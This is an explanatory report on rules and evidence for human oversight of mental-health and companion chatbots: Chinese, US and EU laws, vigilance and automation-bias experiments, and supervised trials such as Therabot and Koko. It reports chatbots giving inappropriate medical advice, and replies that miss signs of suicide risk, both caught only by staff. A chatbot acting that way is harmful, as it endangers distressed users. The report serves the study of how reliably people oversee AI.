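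The evidence does not establish that regulation drove companions off the market. Doubao's notice cited product adjustments. An industry observer whom Ma and Zhang interviewed thought the companies wanted to comply and prevent abuse, and also to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance also did not abandon companions. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app. A separate app probably makes it easier to apply the rules to companions and keep the main assistant outside them.

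None of these companies was avoiding the takeover rule, because the agencies had deleted it three months earlier. The withdrawals show that companies may remove a feature even when the rules are fairly flexible, but they can't show how many more would have done so if they had needed operators on duty all night.

### New York and California: refer the user

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 at the start of 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes both. New York requires companies to have a protocol for identifying suicidal ideation, and to tell users that the companion is not human at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. California requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Companies must publish the details of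 this protocol on their websites.

California's disclosure rules depend on the user's age. A company must clearly notify adults that its chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It must always tell users it knows are minors, and must also remind them every three hours to take a break. These notices may keep users from believing that a person is listening, but they don't put users in contact with one.

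According to Epstein Becker Green, neither law requires a company to have an employee read a suicidal message, answer it, or find out whether the user reached help. A protocol can comply if software alone recognises the message and displays the number. A company may include human review in its protocol, and in California its website should then disclose this.

The American laws have one advantage for Joan, because her 11.45 message fits their wording better than it fits China's final rule. They refer to suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide, whereas the Chinese rule requires a clearly expressed intention or a similarly extreme situation. The chatbot would give her a hotline number, but no one would learn of her unless she used it.

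*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with both American laws. It argues that the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and accept the consequences, and that the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Even then, a referral leaves the user to decide whether to seek help. China's Measures take away part of that decision by requiring the company to contact someone whether or not the user wants it to.

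California also lets people sue if they are injured because a company broke the law. Singer and Sheehan note that the prospect of paying damages gives companies latitude in how they reduce the risk. Some might hire reviewers so that a court can't fault them for failing to check messages. Others might avoid human review, because a company whose employee read a suicidal message and did nothing may look worse in court than one whose employees never saw it.

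### Other states and the European Union

Many states followed in 2026. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states as of 25 October 2026, including those of New York and California. There is no federal statute. All twelve state laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for directing anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Moen does not list a duty to provide a human among the requirements common to these laws, though an individual state may require more.

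Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell users that a chatbot is not human. A consumer companion does not normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14's rules on human oversight do not apply to it. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would make Article 14 apply to them.

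| Law | What the company must do when a user talks of suicide | Must its staff read or answer? | Who learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft (December 2025) | Have an operator take over; contact a guardian or emergency contact | Yes, if the user is explicit | The operator and the contact |
| China, final Measures (July 2026) | Intervene, for example by providing help; contact a guardian or emergency contact | No | The contact |
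| New York | Identify suicidal ideation and refer the user to crisis services | No | Nobody, unless the user seeks help |
| California, SB 243 | Follow a published protocol that includes a referral | No | Nobody, unless the user seeks help |
| Other state companion laws | Follow a protocol that includes a referral | Not among their common requirements | Nobody, unless the user seeks help |

### Whether these laws cover a general-purpose assistant

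Joan may have been using an ordinary assistant with no persona, and it is often unclear whether companion laws apply to such assistants. Singer and Sheehan find this ambiguity in the New York and California laws and in the Chinese draft.

The American definitions focus on what the product can do. In 董 and 汪's summary, California's definition is based on humanlike interaction and a relationship that continues over time, while New York's is based on personalised memory, unprompted emotional questions and sustained conversation. New York excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. An assistant that remembers a user's argument with a manager last week and asks how things are going could meet New York's criteria. If the company switched off the memory, the same assistant might fall outside the law, even though Joan's message would be just as serious.

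China's final Measures narrowed the draft's scope to "continuous" emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services unless these involve such interaction. Someone who confides in a work assistant every night for a month is arguably having a continuous emotional interaction with it, but it is harder to argue that Joan's single conversation was continuous.

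Singer and Sheehan describe a more exact test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the standards committee. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". EmoCBT would qualify easily, since it labels each message and chooses its reply based on the label. An assistant that doesn't detect emotion in a separate step might meet only the criterion on style, however much its users confide in it. A company could then escape the rules by removing the component that detects distress, which a safety regulator should want it to keep.

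### Should the law require a human?

The best argument for requiring a human is that a referral leaves the hardest part to the user. Someone who has just written that they want to die must read a number, decide to use it, and explain everything again to a stranger. Many people turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to burden anybody. A company's records will look the same whether the user called the number or closed the app without reading it, so the referral counts that California will require in companies' annual reports can't show how many people got help.

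Unlike a displayed number, a trained operator could ask Joan whether she means suicide or her job, stay with her while she calls someone, and judge whether contacting her sister would help.

But a takeover rule like China's would have reached only some of the people in danger. The operator takes over only after software recognises an explicit statement, so the rule does not help someone who only writes messages like the one Joan sent at 11.20. For the users the software detects, the rule's benefit is how much more a person helps them than a helpline number would. Nobody has measured that difference under any of these laws, and Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that neither the Chinese nor the Californian approach had been tested at scale.

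The cost is easier to estimate. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs, not counting holidays. A small app might not be able to afford even that. For a larger one, suppose that a million people use it each day and one in 20,000 writes something explicit about suicide. Operators would then take over 50 conversations a day. If each takeover lasts 45 minutes and half of them start between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., about five operators will be talking at once during those hours on an average night, and more on a busy one. False alarms would add to the work. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a big company could afford the operators, while a start-up might prefer to shut down the app or block any conversation about suicide.

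Privacy is a more difficult objection because money doesn't solve it. People who use chatbots for support value being anonymous and unjudged. If they learn that certain words bring in a stranger, some will avoid those words, and the software will have less to detect. The objection applies at least as strongly to China's final rule, since many people would rather have a stranger read their worst thoughts than have the company alert a parent.

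If companies withdraw their services, users may lose something they relied on, and some will move to products with fewer safeguards. The Chinese removals make this a realistic concern, but for the reasons above they are poor evidence against operators in particular. A legislature could reduce the risk by applying the duty only above a certain number of users. China already uses a similar threshold for safety assessments, which it requires once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

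Much of the criticism of the Chinese draft concerns a compulsory takeover by someone the user did not expect. A law could instead require the company to offer to connect the user with a person, which would answer Daum's objection for users who accept. For those who refuse, it could require a trained employee to read the flagged conversation before the company contacts a relative. Both rules would still require people on duty at night. A company might meet the first rule by connecting the user directly to a crisis line, but the crisis line would then bear much of the cost, since it would need enough staff to answer.

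## Experiments on how well people supervise machines

Lawmakers who require a professional to review a chatbot's messages assume that the professional will notice the bad ones. Psychologists have tested how well people do similar work since the Second World War, first with people watching radar-like displays and more recently with doctors taking advice from language models.

### Watching for something rare

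In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job. A pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps but occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had only to report these double jumps. They made up just over half a percent of the pointer's movements, according to PsyToolkit, a software library for psychology experiments.

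Observers' performance got much worse within the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, put the first drop at about 10%. They also report that in many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

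In Mackworth's experiments, observers who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Warning observers that they were entering a danger zone and should expect more signals had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, notes that an interruption or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to pay attention did not.

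Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. Observers might get worse at telling targets from ordinary events, become more reluctant to report a target when unsure, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers blamed reluctance and another blamed a declining ability to recognise targets. Some of the recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite support explanations based on reluctance and lapses of attention.

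If a reviewer lets through a message saying that Joan's office "would manage perfectly well without her", the remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who has stopped concentrating needs a break, but one who notices the sentence and lets it go because their last three hundred doubts proved unfounded may need a rule that doubtful messages go to a second reader.

Even people who are not tired miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that resembled airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did.

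### Five harmful messages in a thousand

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 drafts to approve and five of them are harmful, which is close to the rate of double jumps on Mackworth's clock. The table compares three catch rates. The figures in its last column hold only if missing one harmful draft doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss another.

| Share of harmful drafts caught | Caught, on average | Sent to users, on average | Chance that at least one is sent |
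|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 67% |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 92% |

If the reviewer's attention falls so far that they catch 60% of harmful messages instead of 90%, four times as many reach users. Mackworth's observers declined less in their first half hour, closer to a drop from 90% to 80%, but even that would double the number of harmful messages that reach users.

At ten seconds each, reviewing all the drafts takes two hours and 47 minutes. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful drafts in the first half hour and 60% after that will read only 180 drafts before the catch rate drops, and will miss about 1.7 harmful drafts in all, on average.

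A reviewer who approved all 1,000 drafts without reading them would still be right about 995. A company that reports 99.5% accuracy for its reviewers therefore tells the public almost nothing about whether they catch harmful drafts. The useful measure is the share of harmful drafts that reviewers stop, and calculating it requires knowing which drafts were harmful.

### Trusting the machine's answer

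Mackworth's observers watched the clock unaided, but someone who approves AI drafts, or reads messages that software has already labelled green or red, starts with a machine's output and so is open to automation bias. The reviewer might approve a poor reply because it reads well, or skim a worrying message because its label is green. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people are especially prone to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds, as a therapist approving drafts in twenty conversations at once does.

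*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Researchers split 44 physicians into two equal groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

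Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on those cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

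People resist some bad advice from machines. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of those cases, or about 65%.

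Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. A chatbot's reply to someone in distress rarely has citations, but a recognisable CBT technique might reassure a reviewer in much the same way.

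Some trials report very little harm, partly because of the denominator they use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings that pathologists made with AI assistance. In 12 of them, or 0.2%, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the AI's mistake. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists adopted its mistake in about a tenth of the cases where they could have. That rate is still much lower than the dermatologists' rate, which suggests that the bias varies a lot with the task.

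*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots where AI drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. An edit is good evidence that someone read the draft, but weaker evidence that they would have caught a dangerous one, especially if the danger lay in something the draft left out. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. For example, every sentence in the chatbot's warm reply to Joan's 11.20 message could be true, but the reply doesn't ask whether she is thinking about suicide.

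### Whether experts agree on what is harmful

In the 1,000-message example, everyone knows which five are harmful. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists would agree on which replies are harmful. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising and discussing their differences. They then independently scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, rating each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential for harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of AI.

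The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly call anything under 0.40 poor. Their scores diverged most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on replies about ADHD, though they diverged only about 0.14 of a point more on suicidal thoughts than on ADHD, on a five-point scale.

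Figures like these can be low partly because the replies were all similar in quality, which leaves little real difference for raters to agree about. But the psychiatrists also disagreed in a consistent way. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for clarity about AI's limits, and explained in an interview that a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. That colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

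The psychiatrists also started from different concerns, each a respectable basis for practising psychiatry. The more lenient of the two asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and might well have approved the warm message to Joan. The third worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The strictest stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another.

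Clinicians agree far more when the questions they answer are more concrete. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They used a 30-item form that described good and bad conduct, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The clinicians reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall figure for Jafari's psychiatrists was 0.147.

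Even so, Bentley's clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so an ordinary team might agree less often.

Without a shared standard, there is no correct review, even if the reviewer is careful, qualified and unhurried. Whether the reply to Joan goes out depends on who is on shift. A manager who audits the decision mainly learns whether the reviewer thinks like the manager, and averaging several experts' opinions can produce a score that none of them would defend.

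A service can avoid this by choosing its standard in advance. Under Bentley's form, a chatbot that fails to ask about safety when a user may be at risk has shown "high potential for harm", so the warm reply should fail no matter who reviews it. That makes reviews consistent, but it doesn't prove the standard is right. Better evidence would come from what happens to users afterwards, which is hard to predict. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

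### What helps reviewers

Rest has the longest record of success. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in vigilance. A service could therefore rotate reviewers to other work after 20 or 30 minutes, or build short pauses into the queue. Grow Therapy, a US therapy company, has used vigilance research in planning its reviews.

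Feedback is harder to arrange because a reviewer who approves the wrong chatbot reply will probably never hear about it, whereas a radar operator's mistakes may come to light. Seeded test cases, which are scripted conversations with a known correct response, would let a service tell reviewers what they missed and let a regulator test the service.

Seeding also makes harmful drafts more common. Adding 15 scripted harmful drafts to the 1,000 would raise their share from 0.5% to about 2%. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the share of targets varied from 2% to 36%. As it rose, people found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. In an emotional-support service, some false alarms would mean asking a user about suicide unnecessarily, which is usually worth it to catch more real danger, but others might mean calling a relative at midnight without good reason.

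There is little evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects people from its mistakes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first, but they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one about a third of the time that the AI contradicted them. No group saw the AI's answer first, so nobody knows whether the physicians would have done worse that way. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether its opinion came first or second, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

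Having reviewers rate the danger in messages like Joan's before the software shows its colour label also gives the service a record of what they first thought. The service can then count how often the label changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

Warnings about specific answers did better in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light showing the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

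The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they miss indirect talk of suicide, as the first model does, the light would be green and the reviewer might be less careful.

Explanations look less promising. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

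### How far this resembles reading distressed conversations

Unlike a double jump, which is obvious to anyone looking at the clock, Joan's 11.20 message is not obvious even to someone reading closely. But a person in trouble is far more interesting than a pointer, which may keep a reviewer alert for longer. The reading may also be upsetting enough to wear the reviewer down sooner, and we can't tell from the clock experiments which effect is larger.

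People don't always get worse at monitoring over time, even in simpler work. In a simulation for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men spent two hours watching a display with 4, 8 or 16 targets. Only the group with 16 targets got slower at noticing the critical signals. A chatbot reviewer with a modest caseload might hold up as well as the groups with fewer targets.

Security analysts who check alerts for signs of a network attack are probably closer to people who review flagged conversations. They go through large numbers of alerts one at a time, and most are false, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out. Both jobs require reading and judgement as well as staying attentive.

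The trials with doctors also resemble chatbot oversight in that professionals were judging a language model's prose. But the researchers planted errors in half the cases, a hundred times the rate in the 1,000-message example, and the Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Reviewers who see one harmful draft in 200 and have ten seconds for each would probably miss more. On the other hand, a therapist who has known a client for a year has an advantage that the doctors, working from written cases, lacked. The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be read as forecasts for a chatbot service, although the advice to rest reviewers and test them seems safe enough to apply there.

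### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks this kind of evidence undermines laws that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that governments impose this requirement without checking whether people can do the job, and that mostly they can't. He argues that the requirement also legitimises flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

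Green was writing about government decisions, but the argument also applies to a clinic that promises to supervise its chatbot in a way no outsider can check. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

Human review does work for some tasks. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a reviewer can check a dictated note against what the speaker said, whereas the reply to Joan has no original to compare it with, and experts may disagree about what it should have been.

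A defender of oversight could also say that poor review is better than none. In the 1,000-message example, even the tired reviewer stops three of the five harmful messages. Whether this answers Green depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If the company would release the same chatbot anyway, the reviewer has spared three people a harmful message. If regulators allow the chatbot only because of the promised reviewer, two people receive harmful messages from a product that the company might otherwise have made safer before release or not released at all.

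Green's critics can add that catching bad drafts is only part of the job. Someone has to take over the conversation or ring Joan's clinic, and a person with the authority to do that is useful even if software detects most of the problems. This is a good argument for having staff on duty, but not for having them spend their time approving every message.

Like Green, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) doubts that people review AI output effectively and consistently, but it treats this as a problem for which health systems should prepare their clinicians. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA that goes further than Green. Its authors argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together, so physicians who oversee it might make care worse. That claim is easiest to test for diagnosis, where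 later tests often reveal who was right. To test it on replies to someone in Joan's position, researchers would first have to agree on what makes one reply better than another.

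## Trials in which a person approved or watched every message

A few research teams have had people read every reply a working chatbot sent, or approve each AI suggestion before it went out, and have recorded what these reviewers did. These studies are the nearest to a direct test of close oversight, but they are small, and most excluded people in Joan's state of mind.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz have been developing at Dartmouth College since 2019. It runs on language models that the team trained further on therapy conversations selected by experts. A separate model screens users' messages for signs of a crisis. If it finds any, the app offers a button that contacts 911 or a crisis line. The user can also keep talking to the chatbot, according to the news site CrisisTalk.

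*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, then randomly gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. All the participants had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to talk, and they could use it for another four weeks without the prompts.

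Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions. The table uses figures from The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog post reviewing the trial. For anxiety and weight concerns, the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

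| Outcome | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression: average fall on the PHQ-9, a 27-point questionnaire | 6.1 points with Therabot, 2.6 on the waiting list | 7.9 points with Therabot, 4.2 on the waiting list |
| Generalised anxiety: Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns: Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

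Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), gives more striking figures, with symptoms falling by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. But those percentages measure users' change from before the trial, and people on the waiting list also improved. After four weeks, the gap between the groups on the depression questionnaire was 3.5 points. A fall of five points is usually considered large enough to matter to a patient. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than that, but a good part of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot.

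### What the Therabot staff did

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after the app had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Heinz and colleagues report 13 such corrections, for example when Therabot had given medical advice. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts.

Staff stepped in 15 times because of something a user had said and 13 times to correct the chatbot. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, mentions only the 13 corrections. Someone who read only that review would conclude that the staff's job was to fix the chatbot's mistakes. Better software would not have made the other 15 interventions unnecessary.

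Both numbers are small compared with the number of messages staff had to read. About 95% of the people given Therabot used it, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That is a tenth of the rate in the earlier 1,000-draft example, so staff may well have missed other bad replies. Nobody planted known errors to check, so the 13 corrections are only a minimum count of bad replies.

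Olisaeloka and colleagues call this the most rigorous human-in-the-loop approach among the studies they reviewed. But the team monitored messages live rather than approving them before they were sent, so all 13 of those replies reached users and stood uncorrected until someone got in touch. Heinz said the team had to be able to intervene "possibly right away", and Dartmouth reports that use sometimes rose in the middle of the night.

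Other researchers have accepted much longer delays. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff checked the conversations two or three times a week for anything alarming the chatbot had said. That schedule may be reasonable for people trying to quit smoking, but a message like Joan's could go unread for three days.

The Therabot team also reduced the risk before the trial's chats began by excluding people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Staff still had to step in 15 times for safety reasons. A service open to the public would have no screening interview, so its staff would presumably need to step in more often per user.

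### Why the trial cannot separate the chatbot from its supervisors

The Therabot trial compared people who used the chatbot under staff supervision with people on a waiting list who had neither, so it measured the combined effect of the chatbot and the supervision. To learn what the supervision added, researchers would have to randomise people to the same chatbot with or without it, and an ethics board would be unlikely to let them leave a group of depressed people unsupervised. A more realistic trial would have staff answer emergency flags in both groups but read every reply in only one.

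The staff contacts probably account for little of the average improvement in symptom scores. Staff got in touch with participants at most 28 times. Assume that each contact went to a different person with depression, and that about 72 of the Therabot users had depression, in line with the whole sample. For the contacts alone to explain the 3.5-point gap, each would have had to lower that person's score by about nine points, which a single call or message is unlikely to do.

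Supervision could also have helped less directly, since people who know that a university team is reading may trust the chatbot more or take the exercises more seriously. Comparison with a waiting list can't rule this out or show how much of the improvement came from having anything to talk to every day. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave their comparison group an ordinary chatbot in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* and found no significant difference between the groups in depression or anxiety. Their trial was a small feasibility study of a different product, so it doesn't contradict the Therabot result, but it does show how much easier it is to outperform a waiting list than an ordinary chatbot.

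Staff read the messages mainly to prevent serious harm, which would hardly change the average scores if it happened to one participant in a hundred. Nobody knows what would have happened after those 28 moments if staff had not been there. The trial is decent evidence that Therabot relieves symptoms better than waiting does, but it is very little evidence that Therabot would be safe alone, and the researchers don't present it as such. Heinz shares Jacobson's view that generative AI still needs human oversight in mental health care. Heinz says in Geisel School of Medicine's *Researchers Weigh the Use of AI for Mental Health* that nobody can guarantee how such a model will respond in a particular situation.

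In *Q&A with professor Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), published in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, Jacobson also warned that the results were specific to Therabot and said the team wanted to test it next against human therapists. Until someone runs that trial, the university announcement's claim that Therabot's results match those of outpatient therapy rests on comparing separate studies of different patients.

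Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several more trials were finishing or about to begin in July 2026, and that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring Therabot into use. A month later, Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz told Valley News (2026) that it had no public release date and might never be released. Some participants had been sorry when the trial ended, and the team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

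### Approving suggestions on TalkLife

Valley News describes Vermont's new law as requiring a professional to review AI-generated advice before it reaches a patient, the stricter of the two readings discussed earlier. Therabot's staff read replies after they were sent, so their review would not have met that requirement. Trials in which a person approved messages before they were sent are harder to find, and the largest one covered here involved volunteers rather than therapists.

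TalkLife is an online platform where people write about their troubles and other users reply. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI tool called HAILEY, which the team built to help these peer supporters, and a trial with 300 of them. The supporter writes a reply and can then ask HAILEY for help. HAILEY suggests sentences to add or swap, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" The reply changes only if the supporter accepts a suggestion.

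The researchers gave every participant a short lesson in empathy, then asked each to answer ten real TalkLife posts. A randomly chosen group had help from HAILEY, and the rest wrote alone. TalkLife users who had not taken part then compared the replies. They found the HAILEY-assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37% of the time, and rated the two equal in the rest. A program that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the others 1.48, a rise of about 20%, though both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The rise was largest, at 39%, among supporters who said they found it hard to write replies.

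The study also shows how people use an AI system's suggestions when looking at them is optional. Among 116 HAILEY users whose habits the researchers classified, about 22% never asked for a suggestion and 16% asked on every post. Only three people both asked every time and used the suggestions they got. When people looked at suggestions, they most often clicked to insert them directly, while others reworded the idea.

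Sharma and colleagues conclude that the supporters did not rely too heavily on the AI. How often the supporters used it fits that conclusion, but frequency of use is much weaker evidence about automation bias, because a supporter who consults the AI only half the time may still accept every bad suggestion it gives. The researchers didn't plant any bad suggestions, so the study can't show whether supporters would have rejected them.

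The paper also suggests that supporters who never asked HAILEY for help could have benefited from it, since their replies had the lowest empathy score, 1.13. But supporters who had no access to HAILEY averaged 1.48, so those who had it and ignored it were probably less skilled or less interested to begin with.

The trial also provides little evidence about dangerous situations. For safety, the researchers ran it outside the TalkLife platform and removed posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They measured the empathy in the replies, not how the people who wrote the posts felt about them. The researchers would have removed Joan's 11.45 message but might have kept her 11.20 message, and HAILEY could have made a supporter's reply to it warmer without adding the question about suicide. Wen and colleagues' psychologists had the training to notice that the question was missing, but most peer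 supporters do not.

### Koko and the question of consent

Koko, another peer-support service, sent AI-drafted messages to real people in a test that its co-founder Rob Morris described on Twitter in January 2023. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered before ChatGPT, drafted replies, and a human supporter could send, edit or discard each one. Morris said the test covered about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. He said recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages that humans wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, because simulated empathy felt empty.

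Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them, and researchers asked why no ethics board had reviewed the test. Morris answered that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it during the few days it ran. In the United States, federal rules on consent mostly cover research that the government funds or that companies submit to the FDA, so they often do not apply when a private company tests its own service.

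Part of the dispute is about whose consent counts. A supporter who chooses to use AI drafts has consented to them, but the recipient has not, unless someone tells them before they read the message. Having a human approve each message doesn't solve this and may make it worse, since a real person's name on the message suggests that the person wrote it.

Koko's results are also much weaker evidence than TalkLife's. They come from one founder's summary, which doesn't report how often supporters changed drafts or what problems they caught. The response time halved, which is good for people waiting for an answer, but it could also mean that supporters were approving drafts after barely reading them.

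### Limbic Care in NHS group therapy

In Therabot's trial, staff supervised the chatbot but did not treat the users. NHS patients used another chatbot, Limbic Care, alongside group CBT, so they had people treating them as well as people supervising the chatbot. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, clinicians supervised its use, and the service constantly monitored conversations for harmful responses. Limbic Care runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, with other models that interpret what the user writes and help keep the conversation safe.

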